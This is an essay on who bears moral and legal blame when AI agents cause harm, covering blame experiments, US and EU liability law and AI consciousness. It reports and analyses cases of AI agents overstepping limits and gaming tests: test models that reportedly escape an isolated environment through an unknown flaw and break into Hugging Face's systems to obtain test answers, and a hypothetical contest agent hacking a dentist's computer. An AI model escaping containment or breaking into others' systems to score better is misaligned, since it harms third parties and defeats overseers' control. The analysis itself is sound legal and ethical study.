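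### Whom do people actually blame?

Experiments suggest that many people don't balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, though Sparrow wrote that we usually do. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the answers of 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each person read one of 12 versions of a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether anyone fell ill. About 43 people read each version.

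Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. Stuart and Kneer treated knowingly running the risk as recklessness. Participants considered the action about equally wrong whoever did it. Blame depended far more on knowledge (an effect size of 0.22 on a standard scale from 0 to 1) than on the kind of agent (0.04). Participants also attributed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three kinds of agent. When they could say that the agent merely "had information" about the pollution, they didn't favor this wording more for the robot than for the human.

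The robot nevertheless got somewhat less blame than the human or the company, most clearly when people fell ill. Readers also blamed it less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. This is surprising because people usually blame humans more for worse results. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people want to find a human who will take responsibility, and so play down the robot's guilt. This explanation is a guess, and the finding itself is uncertain because the difference in blame was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

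The earlier experiments that Stuart and Kneer review also had mixed results. In studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues, about 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. People blamed an AI system as much as a human for making parole decisions based on racist assumptions. In two studies of car accidents, people blamed the AI driver more than the human driver. But in stories based on real events, such as a program posting hate speech, people usually thought the AI system was less at fault than a human would have been.

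Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people wanted to punish AI systems even though they doubted that the punishment would achieve its aims. This fits Danaher's claim that the desire for retribution can persist without a suitable target. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, more recent work by Hyungrae Noh found that ordinary people readily treat AI as a moral agent while denying that it is conscious, and that they spread responsibility across the people and machines involved.

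None of this shows whether people are right to blame a machine. Reading a paragraph about a farm robot is also very different from dealing with an AI agent that has just deleted your files and written you an apology. An older study that Danaher cites suggests the apology might matter. Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, but blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. Today's agents are highly autonomous and explain themselves fluently, so the two effects would work against each other.

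### Does blame move between machines and people?

If people treat blame as a fixed amount, blaming the contest agent will help the firm. Stuart and Kneer report earlier research in which the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. Danaher warns that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame, for instance by making them look more human. The finding that people blamed the robot less after real harm gives some hope that this would not work in serious cases. However, participants in the fertiliser experiment rated only Jarvis, so it can't show whether they blamed the farming company instead. In a better test, every participant would read the same story, but half would rate only the company and half would rate both the company and the robot. If the second group blamed the company less, the robot would be drawing blame away from it.

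Blame can also fall on a person who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In the Herzberg case, prosecutors charged the test driver and not the company. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some blame, but the company had given her the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

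Danaher cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, however, and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes. Danaher fears that a similarly strict rule for the makers of robots would punish people who don't deserve it.

Adding a human supervisor to an AI system can create the same unfairness. Suppose the software firm had asked a junior employee to watch 50 agents overnight, each issuing commands faster than he could read them. After the break-in, the firm could truthfully say a human had been in charge. But he could be to blame only if he had a realistic chance of noticing the intrusion and the ability to stop it. If he had neither, the firm should answer for giving him an impossible job.

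## Which people and companies does the law hold liable now?

Courts can order a company to pay, or to change what it does, without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. A break-in in July 2026 has begun to show how this might work for AI agents. Models that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Like the contest agent, they broke into someone else's computers to do better at a task.

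### The Hugging Face break-in

To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI tested them without the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. The models could install software through one internal service but were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its live systems to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated.

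Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew whose AI agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. The company rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

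Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, though it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Alabama's attorney general, however, subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

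Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September. On 12 November four campaign groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites this break-in and others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. All three cases were at an early stage in December 2026, and there had apparently been no criminal charges.

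### Computer crime in three situations

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Its first offence, in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, applies to a person who has "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization" and obtained government secrets. The offence covering ordinary data theft requires intentional access. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains.

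Prosecutors would charge a person or a company, so they would have to prove what that person or company knew, but not that the model knew anything. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird's advice to clients, distinguishes three situations, which the contest agent can illustrate.

In the first case, a manager at the software firm types, "Break into the dentist's computer and use it." The agent is then a tool, and the manager is guilty if he knew he had no permission, even though the agent worked out how to get in. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases of AI-enabled hacking, but the order did not widen the law.

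In the second situation, the manager types only "win". Alston & Bird suggest that a court might consider whether the break-in was foreseeable enough from that instruction for the manager to count as knowingly taking part. This stretches the word "knowingly", because a manager who should have foreseen the break-in but didn't was careless, and carelessness is not enough for this crime. The prosecutor would need evidence of what the manager actually knew, such as an email from a colleague saying that the agent had done the same thing the week before.

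In the third situation, neither the developer nor the user anticipated this kind of behavior. OpenAI would say the Hugging Face case fits this description, since nobody at the company told the models to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the current Act for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, thinks only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know its models could behave this way.

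Kajunju is right that developers can't keep being surprised when models hack, but knowing that models sometimes hack is different from knowing that one of them is entering a particular computer. A parcel company with 10,000 vans can be sure that one of its drivers will speed today, but we would not say the company is knowingly speeding.

As the risk of a break-in grows, it gets harder to distinguish a developer that knew its agent might break into a computer from one that knew it would. Suppose a developer finds that its agent breaks into an outside computer in 2 per cent of tests, then runs 300 more tests without changing anything. The chance of at least one more break-in is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8 per cent. Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that their conduct will cause a result if they are aware that the result is practically certain. A prosecutor could therefore argue that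 the developer knew it would cause a break-in, even if it didn't know whose computer would be next. The developer could reply that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access to a computer, and that it expected a break-in but did not intend one. Alston & Bird found no criminal case under the Act about hacking by an autonomous agent, so both arguments remain untested.

Paul Ohm, a law professor, made the case for a prosecution at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports about OpenAI, they would read like a criminal indictment. They would, but mostly because the replacement supplies a mental state that nobody can verify in the agent. An employee who steals a password has a guilty mind, and US federal law generally attributes an employee's crime to the company if the employee was doing the company's work and meant to benefit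 it.

### Wilful blindness

Defendants cannot always escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. In the leading US case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha could be liable as if it had known about SEB's patent.

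According to FindLaw's summary of *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is willfully blind to a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Supreme Court meant this standard to be harder to meet than recklessness or negligence. The case was civil, but the Congressional Research Service thought the same standard might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge (*Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, 2011).

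Suppose the manager of the software firm notices that the agent has far more computing power than the firm has paid for. She thinks it has probably taken over someone's computer, so she turns off the log to avoid finding out. She meets both requirements. If she leaves the log running but doesn't read it, she has probably not taken a deliberate step to avoid the truth. If she assumes that the developer is giving out free computing power, she doesn't meet the first requirement, however foolish the assumption.

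OpenAI's decision to switch off its filters does not fit the doctrine of wilful blindness well, because it did so to measure what the models could do, not to avoid finding out. A prosecutor would need to find someone who strongly suspected a break-in and chose not to look. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring a sign might be wilful blindness if someone understood what it meant, but missing one is at most negligence.

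The doctrine also gives companies a slightly perverse incentive not to investigate their agents. It applies only to people who already suspect something, so a company that never investigates may be safer from prosecution than one that investigates a little and then stops. Civil law partly offsets this incentive, because failing to investigate can itself be negligent.

### When the owner has said no

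A refusal makes knowledge much easier to prove. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns Comet, an AI-powered browser that logs in to customers' Amazon accounts with their consent and shops for them. According to Alston & Bird, Amazon said it had expressly withdrawn permission and taken technical measures to keep Comet out, but the visits continued. Amazon sued under the federal Act and its California counterpart.

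The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. She found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, because Comet's access to password-protected pages could be unauthorised even though customers had agreed to it. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and in July 2026 the injunction was on hold while the appeal was pending.

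The judge looked mainly at Amazon's refusal and what happened after it, and did not need to consider what Comet understood about Amazon's wishes. If the dentist had written to the software firm after the break-in and the agent had come back the next night, the firm could hardly have denied knowing that it had no permission. The case gives less guidance on a first intrusion, when the victim has had no chance to object.

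The federal Act also allows victims to sue for damages, normally only if their losses total at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an attack counts, so Hugging Face would probably pass that threshold. But it would still have to prove that OpenAI acted with the required state of mind, and a prosecution would probably fail on that point too.

### California's ban on one defence

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02, holding the airline responsible whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

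The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), used this case to explain a California bill that has since become section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The section took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. The defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell made clear in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that this rule applies to civil cases and does not affect criminal charges.

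Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

The software firm could therefore not defend itself in California by saying that the agent acted on its own. But it could argue that a careful firm would not have expected an agent in a programming contest to break into a dentist's computer. A lawyer might use almost the same facts to support both arguments. The statute's main effect is to keep the first defence from succeeding in future. That is probably a smaller change than its supporters hope, since the Senate's analysts knew of no case in which that defence had succeeded.

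LASST relies on this section in its suit against OpenAI. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new section prevents OpenAI from blaming its models, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is probably the hardest part of its case.

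Because Hugging Face is not part of the case, LASST must also show that it has standing, meaning enough of a stake in the matter to sue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. LASST is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to access computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

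Bonta has chosen claims that depend less on what anyone knew about this particular attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures, competed unfairly and created a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers dangers to the community such as a polluted river. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told reporters the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

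The fines would probably matter less than the other remedies Bonta wants. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. Counting every misleading statement to every customer would produce a far larger figure. He also wants the court to change how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the practices he complains of (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

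### Negligence

A person who wants compensation usually starts with a negligence claim. She must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. To show that the harm was foreseeable, she only has to prove that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen harm of that general kind, not that the defendant did.

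Hugging Face could make a fairly strong case that OpenAI did not take reasonable care. OpenAI was running hacking tests with its filters off, which gave it reason to watch them closely. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In late June, an alert led its staff to one of these evaluations, and they advised that it did not have to stop. OpenAI would answer that its care should not be judged with hindsight, that it kept the models in an isolated environment, and that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A court would have to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken at the time.

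OpenAI may also dispute causation. If it had stopped that evaluation in June, another might have led to the same break-in in July. Hugging Face would have to show that better precautions would probably have prevented its loss.

The kind of loss can be the hardest issue in a negligence claim. Courts in the United States and England often refuse to award damages for financial loss, such as the bill for an investigation, unless it follows from an injury or damage to property, and they don't all treat lost data as damaged property. The dentist might prove that the firm was careless and still have to argue about whether she can claim for the loss of six years of patient records.

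A court could also reduce her damages for her own carelessness, because her computer was badly protected and the agent guessed the password. If she lost $40,000 and the court thought her 25 per cent responsible, it would normally award her $30,000. California's new section still allows defendants to argue that the victim was partly at fault.

### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Employers must pay for their employees' wrongs at work even if they chose, trained and supervised those employees carefully. If the software firm's courier hits a cyclist while delivering a package, the cyclist can claim from the firm without showing that the firm itself did anything wrong. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, the dentist would not have to prove that the firm was careless.

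The reasons for the rule fit AI agents quite well. The firm decides what work to hand over, profits from it, and can prevent or insure against accidents better than a stranger can. The rule would also stop companies from reducing their liability by replacing employees with software.

An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a wrong, which makes the rule hard to apply to AI agents. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. On this view, the contest agent committed no wrong for the firm to answer for, just as a courier's van commits no wrong when its brakes fail. This difficulty partly led the Institute for Law & AI to propose legal duties for AI systems.

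Companies can face less liability if an AI agent is treated as a tool than if it is treated as an employee, even though calling it a tool leaves them nobody else to blame. The user of a tool is generally liable only for their own fault, whereas an employer can be liable without any. If a firm had tested its agent well and limited its access, but the agent still caused harm, the firm would pay nothing as the user of a tool but would pay for all the harm as an employer.

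Treating an AI agent as an employee could also require a court to consider the agent's mental state. A courier's employer is liable for the courier's bad driving, which a court can judge from conduct alone. But a claimant who alleged fraud by an AI agent would have to prove that the agent knew its statement was false, or persuade the court to use a functional or objective test instead.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that the software Workday sells to employers for screening job applicants discriminates. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of his case to continue, because employers had arguably delegated part of their hiring to Workday and so made the company their agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over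 join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling settled whether the software had discriminated.

In Lin's analysis, the agent was Workday, the company, so she did not have to decide whether its program could be anybody's agent. The claims that went ahead did not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. A rule that rejects far more older applicants than younger ones can be unlawful even if nobody wanted that result, unless there is a good enough reason for the rule.

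### Defective products

A person injured by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer if she proves that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. She doesn't have to show who made the mistake. In the United States, courts disagree about whether software is a product. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go ahead.

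The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. To decide whether it is, a court must consider, among other things, whether the product can go on learning after it is sold.

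Two rules in the Directive help claimants who can't see inside an AI system. Under the first, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as logs or test results, though only as much as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

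The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is so technically complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, or proving that it caused the harm, the court must presume either one if she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

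Suppose an Italian hospital uses an AI agent to manage prescriptions, and the agent gives a patient a drug she is allergic to. She suspects a faulty update but can't show how the model chose the drug. She could obtain the logs. If they were too complicated to prove a defect, a court might still presume one once she had shown it was likely, and it would not have to decide whether the agent understood what an allergy was.

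Manufacturers can still escape liability in some cases, for example by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may limit this defence. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough, and the public reports of 2026 would make the defence hard to use after a break-in.

However, the Directive has large gaps, and both break-ins discussed here fall into them. Only human beings can claim, which excludes Hugging Face. The Directive also covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, so a dentist in Milan could not claim for her patient records, though a patient could claim if the missing records led to an injury. OpenAI's research model would probably be outside the Directive because the company was still testing it and had not put it on the market.

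In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, which companies could also have brought. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed the causal link. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. The Milanese dentist would therefore have to sue under Italian law, without the special presumptions.

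### Liability without fault

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for the harm even if they were as careful as possible. Blasting rock near houses is the standard American example. The claimant must prove that the activity belongs in this category and that it caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

One could argue that running skilled hacking agents with their filters off is similar, since OpenAI's experience suggests that they remain dangerous even when a developer tries to contain them. But the usual American test requires a high risk of physical harm, and data theft is not physical harm. The argument would be much stronger for an agent that controlled a chemical plant.

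The old common-law rules about animals may be a better model. A person who keeps a lion is liable if it hurts someone, however strong the cage was. A dog's keeper was traditionally liable in this way only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. In both cases, the court could ignore what the animal intended.

Under a similar rule for AI agents, the software firm might not pay for the first break-in by an agent with a clean record, but it would pay for the second even if it had been careful. A developer that had already published a warning about such behaviour would pay from the first. The rule's weakness is that the first victim gets nothing unless someone was careless, and the first incident with a capable agent could be the worst. A legislature might therefore make firms liable from the first incident for agents with strong hacking skills, as the law does for keepers of lions.

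The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If "unintended" means that the developer did not intend the action, a court would not have to consider the model's own intentions, and the company could no longer defend itself by showing that no human planned the action. The draft was not law in early December 2026.

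### Which claims depend on the machine's mind?

The table compares the main routes. In most of them, the hardest thing to prove concerns the company.

| Route | What someone must prove about the defendant | Does the machine's mind matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | It acted knowingly or intentionally | No |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | No |
| Employer's liability | The wrongdoer was working for it | Only if the wrong itself requires a state of mind, as fraud does |
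| Product liability | It made a defective product | No |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | It carried out the activity | No |
| Public nuisance | It created or helped to create a danger to the community | No |

An agent's functional states can still be useful evidence. A warning in the contest agent's log could help the dentist's lawyer prove that the loss was foreseeable and, because the agent continued despite it, that the product was defective. Neither argument depends on whether the agent believed the warning.

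The answers in the last column also explain why the lawsuits against OpenAI have not become trials about machine consciousness. Lawyers argue about what OpenAI's staff knew in June, what the company told the public and whether its testing environment was good enough. Courts regularly deal with such questions about people and documents.

### England and Wales

In 2022, the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended that when a car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat should not be guilty of offences that arise from how it drives. Instead, a company that vouches for the car's safety should answer to a regulator. Parliament adopted the main idea in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the full system was not yet in force in 2026.

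This scheme assigns responsibility in advance, so if a self-driving car runs a red light, nobody has to establish what the software detected or whether the passenger could have reacted in time. It suits cars because the government can require approval for every model before it goes on the road. Safe behaviour is much harder to specify in advance for a general-purpose agent, which can work for a dentist and enter a programming contest on the same day.

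*AI and the Law*, a broader discussion paper the Commission published in July 2025, considers how autonomous systems could cause harm for which no person is liable. It mentions legal personality for AI as one possible response, without recommending it. The Commission has also begun to review the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which people in Britain claim for defective products. The Act implemented the EU's 1985 directive, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical object. Britain has left the EU and does not have to adopt the new Directive, so for now an English patient harmed by a hospital's AI agent might have to prove negligence where an Italian patient would not.

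## Which mistakes should a rule for uncertain minds avoid?

Most of these claims allow a court to compensate a victim without considering the machine's mind. A legislature does have to consider it when deciding whether to blame or punish AI agents, or to rule this out permanently. Since the doubt about AI minds may never go away, the legislature has to choose which mistake it would rather risk. It could blame a system that lacks the capacities blame requires, or exempt one that has them.

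### How sure is sure enough?

Criminal lawyers have long weighed a similar pair of mistakes. The eighteenth-century judge William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the 1960s John Kaplan expressed this kind of comparison as a formula, which Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*.

Call the cost of wrongly holding a system culpable A, the cost of wrongly exempting it B, and the probability that it is culpable p. If a court holds the system culpable, the expected cost is (1 − p) × A, because the court is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the court exempts it, the expected cost is p × B. Holding it culpable is therefore the better choice only when

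p > A / (A + B).

If A is ten times B, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

A threshold of 91 per cent is hard to reach because culpability requires several conditions. The contest agent might have to recognise moral reasons, be able to act on them, and know that the computer belonged to someone else. If an investigator were 90 per cent sure of each condition, and the three were independent, the chance that all three held would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so the rule would exempt the agent.

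The harm from a mistake depends on what the court means to do. Wrongly calling an agent careless does little damage, so a modest probability that the description is right may be enough. A mistaken conviction could confuse people about what guilt means and take attention away from the company. B, the harm from wrongly exempting a defendant, is also lower for an AI agent than for a person, because a developer can shut down an exempt agent the same day, while a wrongly acquitted burglar usually goes free. A lower B raises the threshold for blaming the agent.

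### What the formula leaves out

Kaplan considered only how bad mistakes are, but correct decisions have value too. In one of Jellema's examples, convicting a guilty person is worth 1 point, acquitting an innocent person 0, acquitting a guilty person −1 and convicting an innocent person −10. Convicting the guilty is 2 points better than acquitting them, and convicting the innocent is 10 points worse than acquitting them, so the threshold for conviction is 10/12, or 83 per cent. With other reasonable values, the threshold could be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, even if a wrongful conviction is always ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

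People also disagree about how bad each mistake is. In one study, former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists compared restraining a patient unnecessarily with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures. The median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under Kaplan's formula, these answers give thresholds of about 99 per cent for the patient and 12.5 per cent for the psychiatrist. Developers and the victims of AI agents might well disagree as much.

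The probability that an AI is conscious may be harder to settle than the harm each mistake would do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate this probability for current language models. The estimate was 39.7 per cent on a reading of the evidence favourable to consciousness and 0.5 per cent on another reading. Keeping the favourable reading but changing the weight given to different kinds of theory lowered the estimate from 79.3 to 9.9 per cent. Someone who thinks blame requires consciousness, and who sets the threshold at 91 per cent, would not blame the AI on any of these four estimates. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the verdict could depend on which theories that person favoured.

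Someone who predicts whether offenders will commit another crime can later count how many did, and so learn how far to trust the predictions. Jellema describes a method whose predicted risk had to reach 65 per cent before anyone could be 90 per cent confident that the true risk was above 50 per cent. Nobody can work out a similar margin of error for judgments about whether an AI agent is culpable, because there is no list of agents known to have been culpable.

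Courts are wary of such numbers even for human defendants. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a 1983 case, *McCullough v. State*, in which the trial judge told jurors that proof beyond reasonable doubt was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. Nevada's Supreme Court reversed, calling reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative". A legislature could still use the formula to see what raises or lowers the threshold, without asking jurors to calculate anything.

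### Suffering that someone is supposed to deserve

The philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer argues in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* (2015) that seriously harmful blame is justified only if nobody can reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. He imagines that neuroscientists have put a device in Skip's brain that might, at random, take over his reasoning and make him do something terrible. Skip commits a murder, and nobody, including Skip, can tell whether the device caused it. Vilhauer thinks it would be unjust to make Skip suffer in return, even if there were a 99 per cent chance that the device had not operated. But he thinks it would be sensible to detain Skip for a while and watch him.

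Vilhauer's standard for harmless praise is much lower. If a similar device might have caused Pip to save a swimmer from a shark, we may praise Pip even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the rescue was his own doing. The doubt is the same kind in both cases, but praising Pip hurts nobody. By the same reasoning, someone can thank an AI agent for good work without first establishing that it deserves thanks.

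Caruso (2020), in *Justice without Retribution*, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to inflict harm. If the state punishes people because they deserve to suffer, it must show both that they committed the crime and that people can deserve to suffer. This requirement may rule out too much. Vilhauer thinks anyone who finds the free will debate worth having must admit reasonable doubt about whether normal adults act freely, so by his standard nobody should ever face seriously harmful blame. *What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?* disputes that retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve punishment, need such high confidence.

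One can apply Vilhauer's standard to AI agents without sharing his doubts about human beings. The doubts about the contest agent include whether it understands what it does and whether it can suffer, both of which courts normally take for granted in an adult. Retributivists also have their own reason to hold back from punishment, since one of their principles forbids punishing anyone who does not deserve it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014).

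Restraint, correction and compensation do not depend on desert. In *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, Vilhauer discusses Derk Pereboom's comparison with quarantine. A traveller with Ebola has done nothing to deserve confinement, but health officials may confine her because she is dangerous, provided they treat her no worse than safety requires. The same reasoning justifies restricting or retraining the contest agent. Compensation requires only a loss and a rule that makes someone pay.

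Shaw (2024), in *Expanding the Scope of the Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, objects that restraint can be as severe as punishment. Locking up a dangerous man for decades is worse for him than a fine, so she thinks the case for locking him up must meet the same high standard as the case for punishment. It may meet that standard more easily, because it need not show that he would certainly have hurt someone. If pressing a button had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world, we would clearly be justified in using force to stop people from pressing it. Shaw is right about people, but her objection extends to AI agents only if restraint is a hardship for them.

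### If the system can suffer

Experts are divided about whether AI systems can have experiences. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, whose median estimates of the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034 were between 25 and 30 per cent. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Nature* that current systems are not conscious and are unlikely to become so on the present path, according to Gubailovsky's Russian article *Three Reasons Why AI Is Not Conscious*. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming doubts both flat denials and flat affirmations that AI is conscious, and suspects that they are mostly shorthand for moral positions.

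The possibility of suffering strengthens the case against punishing AI agents. If an agent cannot suffer, punishment can't give it the suffering it supposedly deserves. If it can suffer, hurting it without good evidence that it deserves it would be a serious wrong, and a single sanction might affect thousands of copies of the agent.

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes another choice between two mistakes. Wrongly assuming that AI systems feel nothing could cause suffering on an industrial scale, while wrongly assuming that they do feel would waste resources that could have helped people and animals. A common proposal is to take inexpensive precautions once the chance of suffering passes some threshold. McClelland replies that nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. With a threshold of 5 per cent, for example,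 estimates of 39.7 and 0.5 per cent would lead to opposite decisions. Others would avoid building any system whose consciousness is uncertain, but people also disagree about which systems those are.

McClelland suggests asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experience without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, a system with no states that would feel good or bad cannot suffer, even if it is conscious. He would avoid building systems that have such states.

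*The Pain Axis*, a September 2026 study, found a pattern of activity that appears when language models process text about pain. The researchers injected this pattern into models that could press a "relief" button with a harmful side effect, such as deleting a user's family photos. The models pressed the button at most 4 per cent of the time without the injection and up to 70.8 per cent of the time with it. *Is AI Conscious, and Can It Feel Pain?* (Batat, 2026) is unconvinced, because training can produce a believable performance of pain. The result is compatible with a performance, since the models learned the pattern from human writing. But it also shows that the pattern strongly affects what the models do, which makes it the kind of state McClelland wants researchers to study.

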